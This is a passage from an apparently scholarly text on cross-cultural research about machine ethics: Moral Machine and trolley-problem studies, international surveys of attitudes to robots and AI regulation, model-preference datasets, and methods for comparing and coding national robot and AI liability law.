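The team's main explanation is relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. Earlier experiments had shown that people trust someone less if he endorses such sacrifices. The team argues that where friends are hard to replace, people have more reason to avoid views that make them look untrustworthy. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. These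 correlations held after the team controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

A few Asian countries account for most of the correlation, which weakens this explanation. The explanation also depends on a loss of trust in places where relational mobility is low, but that loss has been shown only in Western countries, where mobility is high.

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the man uses physical force and uses the victim's death as a means to save the others. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show which difference people object to. In 2009, Joshua Greene and colleagues separated the two factors in the United States by varying force and intention independently. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated those experiments in 45 countries.

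Bago and colleagues found that people in the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters judged a sacrifice more harshly when it involved physical force. In the West, the effect of force also depended on whether the victim's death was intended. For the East and South, the evidence on this point was inconclusive and changed depending on which participants were excluded.

Both studies therefore support a shared reluctance to kill by force. Their findings on culture are less consistent. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between individualism and answers to these dilemmas, whereas individualism was one of the better predictors in the car experiment. The tasks also differ, and a player who prefers to save the larger group from a car with failed brakes may not approve of pushing someone off a bridge. A country's individualism score is therefore a poor predictor of how its people will answer a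 new dilemma.

### People without a computer

Everyone in the 2020 study's 42 samples could read and use the internet. Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, took trolley problems to a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people in Nicaragua, most of whom grow their own food. They also wrote a version with a cattle stampede, in which a man can close a gate to divert the animals from five people towards one.

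The villagers accepted such sacrifices more often than people in previous studies. They also showed no omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico had found none either. So this bias, which psychologists often treat as part of human nature, may be less common in small, close-knit communities.

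Winking and Koster also describe research among the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, who very rarely chose to sacrifice one person for five. The researchers who studied them attributed this largely to fear that the victim's relatives would take revenge. If that is right, the Yali refused because of the consequences, and it would be a mistake to read their answers as commitment to the rule against killing. They might share a moral standard with people who pull the lever and differ only in the consequences they expect.

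### Objections to the Moral Machine

The players volunteered, and about 70% of them were male. Most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reply that these are the people most likely to buy self-driving cars early. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census on age, sex, income and education, only the preference for sparing pedestrians changed much.

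The reweighting is reassuring about the United States, but it assumes that 60-year-old women who play the game resemble those who do not. The team did not reweight the data for the other 129 countries. McSweeney's objection to Hofstede's IBM samples also applies here, since players in Kenya may be less typical of Kenyans than players in Canada are of Canadians.

Another problem is that the original game forced players to choose between two groups. A player who wanted the car to ignore personal features could only approximate this, for example by always keeping it on course. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to have the car treat both groups equally. Most preferred this to a choice based on personal features.

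The two findings can both be correct. An AMCE of 0.49 for age would result if 49% of players always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age. The second group would still spare the young half the time by chance, bringing the overall rate to 74.5% (49 + 25.5). The AMCE would be the same if every player spared the young about three times in four. So a large AMCE does not show that most people want a car to take age into account. One defence of the forced choice is that a car that ignores age will still hit somebody, and people may reasonably think one outcome is worse without wanting a manufacturer to program that preference.

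Critics also call the dilemmas unrealistic because the car in the game has perfect information about who everyone is and who will die. Awad and colleagues concede this but say they had to simplify the dilemmas to keep the experiment manageable. They argue that society should settle the rules in advance however rare such crashes are, and that cars will also have to divide smaller risks among people on the road.

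Their second point is stronger, but the experiment provides little evidence about it. Giving a cyclist more room slightly raises the risk to an oncoming driver, and a person who would sacrifice one life to save five in the game may have no settled view on how to weigh a small risk against a smaller one. The team acknowledges that preferences may also change after real self-driving cars have killed people.

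### The German rule and the use of such data in law

In 2017, a German government commission issued ethical rules for automated driving. The seventh rule gives human life priority over animal life, in line with what players wanted. The ninth prohibits any choice between victims based on personal features such as age. It leaves open whether a car may be programmed to sacrifice a few people to save more, and bars those who create a traffic risk from sacrificing people who are not involved. In 2021, the German parliament wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal features into the Road Traffic Act.

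A car that follows the ban gives age no weight, which corresponds to an AMCE of 0, while the countries' averages lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. The German rule is therefore further from every country's average than any two countries' averages are from each other. A manufacturer that interpreted "follow local values" as following the majority of German players would break German law.

There is a good case for the law. A rule against choosing victims by personal features is meant to protect people whom others would sacrifice, so it is a weak objection that most people would sacrifice them. Players also favoured executives over homeless people. Anyone who wants the law to adopt the preference for children but not this one needs a reason to treat them differently, and the AMCEs don't provide one. One possible reason is that a child has more years to lose. That argument may be sound, but its soundness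 doesn't depend on whom most players spared.

The data are more useful for anticipating how people will react. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child. The data can also inform questions the law leaves open. Players in all the countries studied favoured saving the larger group, so a German rule that allowed this would probably meet little public resistance on that point.

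The case for adjusting rules to each country is weaker. Awad and colleagues suggest that the German rule about uninvolved people may not carry over to poorer countries, where players are more tolerant of jaywalkers. But a difference of 3.4 points for each standard deviation in the rule of law is little reason to adopt a different traffic code.

Some researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, and others have combined players' choices into a voting rule for cars. Neither use settles whose choices should count. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, raised that question about the original experiment in an interview with Inside Science. The Moral Machine team hoped that governments would hold their own public consultations, and did not claim that its players were the right people to decide.

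## Opinion surveys on robots, AI law and model answers

The Moral Machine team hoped for public consultations, which would ask people directly what they want from machines and the law. Pollsters already ask some questions like this, and these are more relevant to Annie's robot than questions about God or runaway trolleys. But respondents often haven't used the machines or read the laws they are asked to judge.

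### Does Japan welcome robots?

Many writers hold that Japanese people welcome robots while Westerners fear them. Surveys can test that claim better than films and religious traditions can.

Nomura's *General Republics' Opinions on Robot Ethics* compares the answers of 100 people in each of four countries, whom a survey company recruited online in early 2013. They answered three questions in their own words: what they imagined on hearing "robots" and "ethics" together, what ethical problems would arise if robots became widespread, and how to solve them. Nomura left "robots" and "ethics" undefined because he wanted first reactions. Coders sorted the answers into categories. I calculated the last row of the table from his counts.

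| Respondents out of 100 | Japan | USA | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named no concrete problem | 6 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| Mentioned unemployment | 13 | 23 | 18 | 36 |
| Mentioned crime or war | 15 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentioned another problem | 66 | 35 | 53 | 40 |
| Proposed restrictions on robots | 52 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
| Proposed restrictions, as a share of those who named a problem | 55% | 58% | 59% | 38% |

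The Japanese respondents named more problems than the others, which is evidence against the view that they simply welcome robots. Nomura concluded that they took the ethical issues more seriously and were more inclined to restrict robots. His data fit the first conclusion better than the second, because among people who named a problem, Americans and Germans proposed restrictions about as often as the Japanese did, and only the French differed. The restrictions category also covers limits on what robots can do, limits on where people use them, and new laws to enforce such limits, so the Japanese figure of 52 is not a count of respondents who wanted a law.

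*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and concluded that Japan's supposed "robot mania" is far from established. In one of these studies, people of seven nationalities completed a scale of negative attitudes to robots, and Americans were the most favourable. In another, Americans found pictures of robots more likeable than Japanese participants did. In a third, Japanese participants rated robots and humans as about equally unsafe, while French participants felt safer with robots and warmer towards them.

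Experience may explain some of these results better than nationality does. In the French and Japanese study, people who had been around robots for longer were more positive, whichever country they came from. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, were more positive than non-owners after accounting for nationality, although people who like robots are presumably more likely to buy one. However, Lim and colleagues cite work in which South Koreans' greater knowledge of robots did not lead to more favourable attitudes, and they suggest that long exposure in Japan has made people realistic about what robots can do.

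Countries may differ more in what people want a robot to be. When 20 Koreans and 20 Americans drew their ideal robots, the Koreans tended to draw humanlike companions and the Americans something more like a household appliance. In another study, Japanese respondents were more willing than Europeans to use robots for childcare, though the two groups had similar fears. Differences also appear within a single country. In Qatar, Arabic speakers felt closer than English speakers did to a robot that apologised before admitting it did not know something.

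Most of this evidence comes from small samples. The French and Japanese study had 47 French and 22 Japanese participants. If the true gap between two countries is half a standard deviation, a comparison of that size has only about an even chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Lim and colleagues point to low statistical power and to methods so varied that results are hard to generalise. The largest study in their review, with 27,801 people across the European Union, found Europeans ambivalent about robots that care for older people. The most receptive were younger, educated men in cities, rather than the older people the robots would care for.

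Attitudes also depend on what the machine is for. In *Segmentation of ethics, legal, and social issues (ELSI) related to AI in Japan, the United States, and Germany*, Ikkatai and colleagues (2022) asked about four uses: recreating the voice of a dead singer, serving customers, controlling autonomous weapons and preventing crime. The countries differed most over weapons, and Japanese respondents were more concerned about them than the American or German respondents. Because the same person can want a robot to help with childcare and strongly object to one in combat, a single national score for "attitude to robots" averages over separate opinions about different uses.

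### Concern and excitement in 25 countries

National samples give better estimates of what a population thinks. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries. Pew questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in 10 and through an online panel in Australia. The American answers come from two surveys, one of 3,605 people in March and one of 5,023 in June.

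One question was how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both. The survey also covered how much people had heard about AI and how far they trusted their own country to regulate it. These are the percentages for seven of the countries:

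| Country | Mainly concerned | Equally both | Mainly excited | Heard a lot about AI | Trust own country to regulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 44 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 34 | 22 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 51 | 70 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 53 | 41 |
| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 17 | 46 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 14 | 89 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 21 | 55 |

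Japanese respondents appear less concerned than Americans, but their answers are almost identical to those of Germans. If Buddhism or Mighty Atom explains the Japanese figures, the German figures need a different explanation. Few South Koreans are mainly concerned, but few are mainly excited either.

Country explains little of the variation in individuals' attitudes. If pᵢ is the share of people in country i who are mainly concerned, and p̄ is the average of these shares with all 25 countries weighted equally, the variance between countries is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)², and the total variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Pew's figures give about 0.009 and 0.227, so country accounts for roughly 4% of the variance. Reducing the answers to "mainly concerned" or not probably lowers this share, but country also explained little of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey's questions on science and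 technology.

Age can matter more than nationality. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 or over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the 34-point gap between the most and least concerned countries in the survey.

Opinion also changes over time. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found 52% of Americans mainly concerned about AI and 9% mainly excited, compared with 37% mainly concerned in 2021. Young Americans have grown more worried and less excited, according to Pew's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb*. A model tuned to American opinion in 2021 would now be out of date. AI has become a more prominent worry elsewhere too. In a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead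 of immigration and energy security.

### Exposure, income and who gets surveyed

Rich and poor countries differ in their answers, but the results of two major surveys conflict on how. In Poushter and colleagues' data, people in richer countries have heard more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between national income per head and the share who have heard a lot.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found much more contact with AI in emerging economies than in advanced ones, as classified by the International Monetary Fund. The University of Melbourne team, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025.

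| Share of respondents who | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| accept AI systems | 65% | 84% |
| use AI at least every few months | 58% | 80% |
| have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |

In the Melbourne survey, India and Nigeria had the highest AI use, at 92% of respondents. Pew interviewed Indian adults in person at their homes and found that only 46% had heard even a little about AI. Even if all of them used it, the share of users would be half the Melbourne figure. The two surveys were conducted within months of each other, so a sudden rise in AI use cannot explain the difference.

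The likely cause is the sample. Gillespie and colleagues matched their respondents to national statistics on age, gender and region, but this doesn't bring in people who are offline. An online panel misses few people in the Netherlands but a great many in India. In both surveys, people with more education were more comfortable with AI. So part of the gap between advanced and emerging economies could come from comparing ordinary Dutch people with unusually connected Indians. The size of that part is unknown, and the difference in trust may well be real, but 57% can't be taken as the level of trust among all adults in emerging economies.

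Pew interviewed people face to face mainly in middle-income and poorer countries, and by telephone mainly in rich ones. If people are more agreeable in person than on the telephone, the interview method could explain some of the difference between rich and poor countries.

The effect of experience on opinion is also unclear. In South Korea, 39% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, against 19% of those who had heard a little. This compares different people at one moment, and people who like a technology tend to read about it, so the gap doesn't show that learning about AI makes people more excited. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, as the use of AI at work spread quickly, and found that people in most of them were less trusting in 2024. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75%, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed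 the risks fell from 71% to 44%. The comparison over time is better evidence of the effect of wider use, though it used a new sample each time and much else changed in those two years.

Economic hopes may also explain why some countries are more excited about AI than others. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports, from a survey of 30 countries, that the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where most people expect AI to benefit the economy. If economic hopes are the reason, a recession could change the answers without any change in values.

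### Trust in a regulator

People in most places want rules for AI. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents thought regulation was necessary, 76% wanted international laws and 69% wanted regulation by their national government. Only 43% thought current laws were adequate to make AI safe. These attitudes barely changed between 2022 and 2024, although trust in AI fell.

People may want AI regulated without trusting the available regulators. Pew asked how much people trusted each of four authorities "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Across the surveyed countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India.

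The Indian answers suggest that asking people whether they trust their own country to regulate AI mostly measures something other than their views about AI. When asked how AI made them feel, 26% of Indian respondents gave no answer. Only 6% had no opinion about whether India could regulate it well, and 71% of all Indian respondents had "a lot" of trust. Many people who could not say how they felt about AI were quite sure that their country could handle it. When asked whether the European Union could regulate AI well, 31% of the same respondents were unsure or declined to answer.

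Nigerians show the reverse pattern. Only 46% trusted Nigeria to regulate AI, while 79% trusted the United States, 79% trusted China and 72% trusted the European Union. They probably doubt their own institutions and think well of foreign ones, rather than sharing both American and Chinese ideas about AI law.

Party politics has a similar effect. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their own country to regulate AI. In the United States, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican did so, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. The calculation that gave 4% for concern about AI gives about 8% for trust in one's own country and 14% for trust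 in China, so countries differ more in whom they trust to regulate AI than in how concerned they are about it.

Small changes in a question can also change a country's rank. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, reports that the United States came last of all the countries surveyed, at 31%, when people were asked whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. When Pew asked about trust in their country to regulate AI "effectively", 44% of Americans expressed trust, and five countries ranked lower. Different samples and lists of countries could also explain the change in rank. Some findings are similar across surveys. Indonesia was at 76% in Stanford HAI's figures and 74% in Pew's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several large surveys, identifies Southeast Asia as consistently the region most trusting of its governments on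 AI.

These findings give the maker of the care robot little guidance. They show that a German respondent trusts her government to regulate AI, but not whether she thinks the robot should report that an old woman has refused her tablets, or who she thinks should pay if the robot doesn't report it and the woman falls ill.

### Who should pay, and can a robot be punished?

A court that finds the robot at fault could order compensation from its manufacturer, its supplier or perhaps the daughter who set it up. The robot itself could not pay, because it owns nothing. Some lawyers have therefore proposed giving AI systems legal personality, as companies have, with assets from which to compensate victims.

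Lima and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,559 people in the United States about punishing AI for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. Respondents wanted to punish automated agents that did harm. But they did not believe such agents had the mental states that normally make someone deserve punishment, and they did not expect punishment to deter the agents or give victims a sense of justice. They were also unwilling to let an AI hold assets, which it would need in order to pay a fine.

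These answers look inconsistent. Researchers who had asked only whether the machine should be punished might have reported public support for robot liability. The later answers suggest that many respondents were expressing blame and had no particular legal arrangement in mind. A legislature could satisfy much of that feeling by holding the manufacturer accountable.

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults to suppose that an AI could feel pleasure and pain. About a third would grant such an AI legal personhood and standing, the right to bring a case in court, in at least some cases. This share was lower than for any other group in the survey, including animals, companies and people not yet born. Liberals were more favourable than conservatives. Someone who would protect an AI that suffers may still think that no present machine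 does, so these answers are not evidence of support for giving rights to Annie's robot.

Both surveys are American, so they cannot show whether people elsewhere agree. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants in Japan and the United States read about a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. The two groups differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots and in how readily they treated robots as moral agents, but both blamed a robot more than a human for failing to step in. Blame is a moral judgement, however, and someone who blames the robot heavily may still expect the manufacturer to pay compensation.

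### When people rate a model's answers

Survey questions about AI are abstract, but developers have to choose between particular answers. Other surveys therefore show people answers written by a language model and record which they prefer. Developers can use these preferences directly in training.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, published by Kirk and colleagues in 2024, is an early example with an international sample. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online platform for research participants. Each person filled in a questionnaire about themselves and what they wanted from a model, then held several conversations in English. Some conversations could be about anything, while others had to touch on values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the participant's first message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100 before continuing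 with the favourite. The team collected about 8,000 conversations with 21 models, all of which have since been replaced by newer systems.

PRISM links each person's questionnaire to their scores, so researchers can see which people preferred which answers. People from different backgrounds raised somewhat different topics, and the ranking of the models changed depending on whose scores were counted, so a developer who hires raters in one place may get a ranking that doesn't hold elsewhere. PRISM is weaker as a guide to particular countries. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country, and all of them could converse in English and had joined a paid research platform. Response styles also affect the raw scores, but comparing each person's scores for different answers avoids much of that problem.

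Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang et al., 2025), covers fewer countries but has far more people in each. Zhang and colleagues began by comparing the preferences of 15,000 people, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with the answers of 21 language models. People's preferences varied much more than the models' answers did, both within and between countries.

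The finding exposes a flaw in how ratings are usually collected. For example, a woman in Recife might ask whether she should move abroad for work although her parents are ailing. If a model writes four answers that all encourage her to follow her own ambitions, raters who think she should stay cannot express that view. They pick the politest or shortest answer, and the developer learns only which style they prefer. Adding more Brazilian raters would not help, because they would be choosing from the same four answers.

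Zhang and colleagues therefore had the model write sets of answers that deliberately expressed different values. They gathered almost 200,000 comparisons of these answers from more than 3,000 people in the five countries, in several languages. Many of the prompts went to at least ten people, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same text.

Developers also have to choose how to handle the disagreement. Suppose 60% of French raters prefer answer A and 60% of Indian raters prefer answer B. If a developer pools equal numbers of raters from both countries, the preferences split evenly, and the scoring formula from the first section gives both answers the same score, which hides the national difference. Separate scores for each country would put A about 0.4 ahead in France and 0.4 behind in India, but would still override the minority within each country. Scores for smaller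 groups or individuals would reduce this problem but would need many more ratings from each person.

Such datasets record the answers people like, which may differ from the answers they would want others to receive and from those that are legally correct. A rater in Milan may prefer a confident answer about her rights as a tenant to a hesitant one, even if the hesitant one is right about Italian law.

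### A checklist for questions about robot law

A survey comparing countries on robot liability would have to avoid the faults described above. Suppose researchers want to ask people in Japan, Ireland and Finland about a clear-headed woman who refuses her tablets. Her care robot respects her refusal and tells nobody, and she has to go to hospital. The survey question is who should pay.

- Give everyone the same case, and make it concrete. Nomura's respondents each had to decide what "robots" and "ethics" meant, so some were thinking of films and others of factories. The case should specify what the robot did, what the woman had agreed to beforehand and who could have prevented the harm.
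- Have one translator put the text into each language and another, who has not seen the original, translate it back. Gillespie and colleagues used separate translators in this way. Legal words need extra care. German distinguishes *Haftung* (legal liability) from *Verantwortung* (responsibility more broadly), while the Japanese *sekinin* can mean either, so a back-translation can look perfect and still hide a change of question. Asking who should pay the hospital bill is safer than asking who is responsible.
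- Keep blame, payment and punishment in separate questions. The Americans who wanted to punish machines but would not let them own anything show what a combined question would miss.
- Offer "don't know" as an answer, and publish how many chose it. In India, 19% of all Pew's respondents were mainly concerned about AI, but among those who gave an answer the figure was 26%. A reader needs both to compare India with Germany, where almost everybody answered.
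- Reach people who are offline, and use the same method of interviewing in each country where possible. Where it is not, researchers can interview part of one country's sample by each method to see how much the method changes the answers.
- Ask what respondents think the law says now before asking what it should say. Someone who answers that "the manufacturer should pay" may be demanding a reform or describing what he takes to be the existing rule.
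- Then describe the current law in two or three plain sentences and test whether respondents understood it, for example by asking whom a court could order to pay today. Researchers should report the answers of everyone as well as of those who passed, because people with less schooling will fail more often, and dropping them would change the sample more in some countries than in others.

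## Collecting and coding national law on robots and AI

A researcher who wants to tell survey respondents what the current law is will need to do more than search statutes for "robot". Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian on the pavement and breaks her wrist. Few countries have a statute on that specific kind of accident, so lawyers would turn to the rules on defective products, carelessness, traffic and insurance. Most of these rules were written before delivery robots existed, and more than one may apply.

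Researchers also have to separate law from policy, as Barfield, Weng and Pagallo do in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*. A national robot strategy may matter a great deal to a robot company, but it doesn't give a pedestrian grounds to sue.

### Whom to ask

One method is to ask lawyers in each country. The Common Core of European Private Law, a research project that began at the University of Trento in the 1990s, sends invented cases to national legal experts. Each expert reports how a court would decide the case, what legal reasons a judge would give, and what else affects the result, such as social policy. Because the cases are specific, the answers are precise. But a single professor may answer for a whole country, and the published volume can then present a view that colleagues dispute as that country's law. The volumes also take years to appear,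 and a court can change the law in the meantime.

The Law Library of Congress in Washington relies on its own researchers instead. The report described in Law Library of Congress (2019) covered guidelines, ethics codes and government statements as well as law. Price (2019) notes in *Reference* that the Library finished it in January but put it online only in July. The next report, *Regulation of artificial intelligence around the world* (Cantekin, 2023), is 24 pages long and lists only adopted or proposed legislation that specifically refers to AI. The Living Library notes that it leaves out national guidance without legal effect. A country may therefore appear in the 2019 report but not in the 2023 one without having repealed any law. The 2023 list also omits product liability acts that never mention AI, although such an act may well determine who pays when a robot injures someone.

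Databases are easier to keep current. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs an online collection of more than a thousand national AI policies. Government officials supply and update many of the entries, and they have little reason to report that their ministry has dropped a programme. The collection includes strategies, funding schemes and advisory bodies as well as binding laws. The number of entries for a country therefore reflects how active its government is, or how keen to report, more than how strictly it regulates.

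Even in a database of binding rules, counting rows can overstate the number of laws. Digital Policy Alert, a database of rules for the digital economy, has at least nine records of a single Chinese regulation on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026. One record, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services*, covers a design requirement in Article 10, another covers a monitoring duty in the same article, and a third covers the user's right to leave the service. Separate records help readers who want every rule on one subject, but they make it harder to count laws. The English title also varies, with "anthropomorphic" in some records and "humanized" in others, so a search for duplicate titles would miss some.

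Trackers also fall behind. PAI Platform's *China Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Interaction AI Services* still labelled the regulation "Proposed" after an automatic check on 29 April 2026, nineteen days after the government published the final text. The same record gave 1 December 2025 as the date of enactment, but the notice that opened the draft to comment, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), is dated 27 December.

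Governments can also assess themselves. In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published its Readiness Assessment Methodology to help states carry out the AI ethics recommendation they adopted in 2021. A national team, usually with officials and an outside expert, answers questions about the country's law, society, economy, education and infrastructure. Chile was among the first to finish. Officials know about plans and gaps that a foreign librarian would miss, but a ministry may hesitate to write that nobody enforces its privacy law. The result is closer to an official position than to a neutral account of the law, as are governments' submissions to the United Nations on autonomous weapons. Countries also complete the assessment in different years, so some differences between their reports may reflect timing.

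On 7 February 2017 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) announced a public consultation, open to anyone, on the ethical, economic, legal and social issues in a draft parliamentary report on robots. The questionnaire for specialists, which the digital rights group EDRi (2017) completed, had 15 questions about experiences, preferences and effects on industry, followed by six sections on the policy options in the draft. New (2017) complained in *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules* that the questions seemed to invite support for a policy based on fear. Parliament adopted its resolution on 16 February, nine days after the announcement, and EDRi's reply is dated 24 April, so most of the consultation could influence only later work.

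Parliament received 298 replies. McCarthy Tétrault's *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics* reported them, and the copy on Mondaq contrasted "European public opinion" with a Pew survey of 4,135 American adults. The comparison fails because the Europeans had chosen to reply, while Pew had set out to sample a population. EDRi's answers are still useful as a record of what digital rights groups argued in 2017.

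Researchers can also compare laws themselves. In *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, Michael Nagenborg, Rafael Capurro and colleagues (2008) found few rules that dealt explicitly with robots and a vast number that might apply to them. They looked at responsibility, machines that replace people, and telepresence, with examples from medicine, the armed forces and entertainment. RoboLaw, a project that the EU funded from 2012 to 2014, examined self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately. Such studies explain the reasons behind the rules, but researchers choose what to cover and rarely update their work. RoboLaw, for example, ended two years before the EU adopted its data protection regulation and ten years before the AI Act.

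The usefulness of a comparison also depends on which countries it covers. *The Almost People* (Ozturk, 2022) compares German, Italian and Irish law on social robots. Ozturk chose the three countries to represent the EU's legal families, with Ireland representing the common law, in which judges develop much of the law through their decisions. No Nordic country is included, so the maker of the care robot would learn something about Irish law but little about Finnish law.

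### Same facts, different words

Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz's textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law* recommended functional comparison, which compares how legal systems solve the same problem. The researcher describes the facts without legal terms, asks what would happen to the people involved, and only then looks for the rules that produce that result.

Legal terms are a poor starting point because the same term can have different legal effects in different places. In 2023 South Korea amended its Road Traffic Act so that "pedestrian" includes certain outdoor robots, which may therefore use the pavement. Pennsylvania had done much the same in 2020. Someone relying on a word search might mistake this for a step towards legal personhood, but the robots still can't own money or be sued. Brazil's Consumer Defence Code treats anyone injured by a defective product as a "consumer", so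 the woman with the broken wrist is one, although she bought nothing.

"Strict liability" is harder to code, because lawyers use the term for any duty to pay that doesn't depend on carelessness. Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design* that under the EU's product rules the victim must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a car pay for injuries from its operation even if nothing was wrong with the car. Both rules are "strict", but a pedestrian who can't prove a defect may recover damages under the German rule and not under the EU one.

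Sometimes the rule that answers the question is outside liability law. In New Zealand, a public accident scheme pays for injuries, and the victim generally can't sue anyone for compensation. A researcher who searched only for robot liability would conclude that the pedestrian gets nothing in New Zealand, when it may be the country where she gets help most easily.

The same approach works for rules on AI companions. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), relate China's "anthropomorphic interaction services" to New York's "AI companion models". The terms have little in common, but both laws deal with software that maintains an emotional relationship with its user.

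Functional comparison has a bias toward finding similarity. Zweigert and Kötz presumed that developed legal systems reach similar practical results, and told researchers who found a large difference to check their work. This advice helps catch mistakes, but it may also lead researchers to explain away real differences. Asking who pays also leaves out other things law does, such as declaring who was to blame.

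### A record of one accident

To make answers comparable, a coder fills in the same fields for every country. Suppose a manufacturer first sells a delivery robot in Germany in January 2027. A month later, while a restaurant in Hamburg is using the robot, a software fault makes it swerve and break a pedestrian's wrist.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | A delivery robot injures a pedestrian: who pays? |
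| Rule | The manufacturer pays if a defect in the robot or its software caused the injury, even if nobody was careless. The restaurant also pays if its own carelessness contributed. |
| Source | Manufacturer: Product Liability Act, Federal Law Gazette 2026 I No. 321. Restaurant: Civil Code, section 823. |
| Binding force | Statutes that courts must apply |
| Date | New act published 27 October 2026; covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
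| Level of government | National; the new act carries out an EU directive |
| Confidence | High for the manufacturer, medium for the restaurant |
| Dissent | Lawyers may disagree on whether the restaurant, as the robot's keeper, must pay even without carelessness |

The rule would be misleading without an account of how claims are proved. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that once the pedestrian has made her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also order outsiders such as a software supplier to disclose evidence, but their refusal doesn't create that presumption. Software counts as a product in its own right. Under the draft described in Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, a connected navigation service can count as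 a component, so a fault in the robot's maps could make the robot defective.

The entry under dissent comes from the Road Traffic Act. Its strict liability rule for keepers has long exempted most vehicles that can't exceed 20 kilometres an hour, which would cover a pavement robot. But since 2021 the exemption has excluded certain autonomous vehicles, and it is unclear whether a robot of this type is one of them. A coder who wrote only "strict liability, manufacturer" would hide this uncertainty. The field is for disagreement about what the law is, so an industry group's view that the act is too harsh belongs in a record of political positions.

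Dates need similar care. The EU directive originally applied to products marketed "after 9 December 2026", and the old rules to those marketed before that date, so neither covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording in May to "after 8 December". Six months later, The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) still gave the old date.

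The dates of issue, publication and entry into force should each have their own field. For China's measures on ethical review of AI, the American law firm Latham & Watkins gives 20 March 2026 as the date of issue, while the Chinese firm Han Kun (2026) says the government published them on 2 April, with immediate effect. Both dates may be right if the agencies signed the text on the first and released it on the second.

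### When two coders disagree

Even with good fields, two people may read the same law differently. Suppose two coders independently label 100 answers about accidents as "strict liability" or "other", with these results:

| | Coder B: strict | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: strict** | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| **Coder A: other** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

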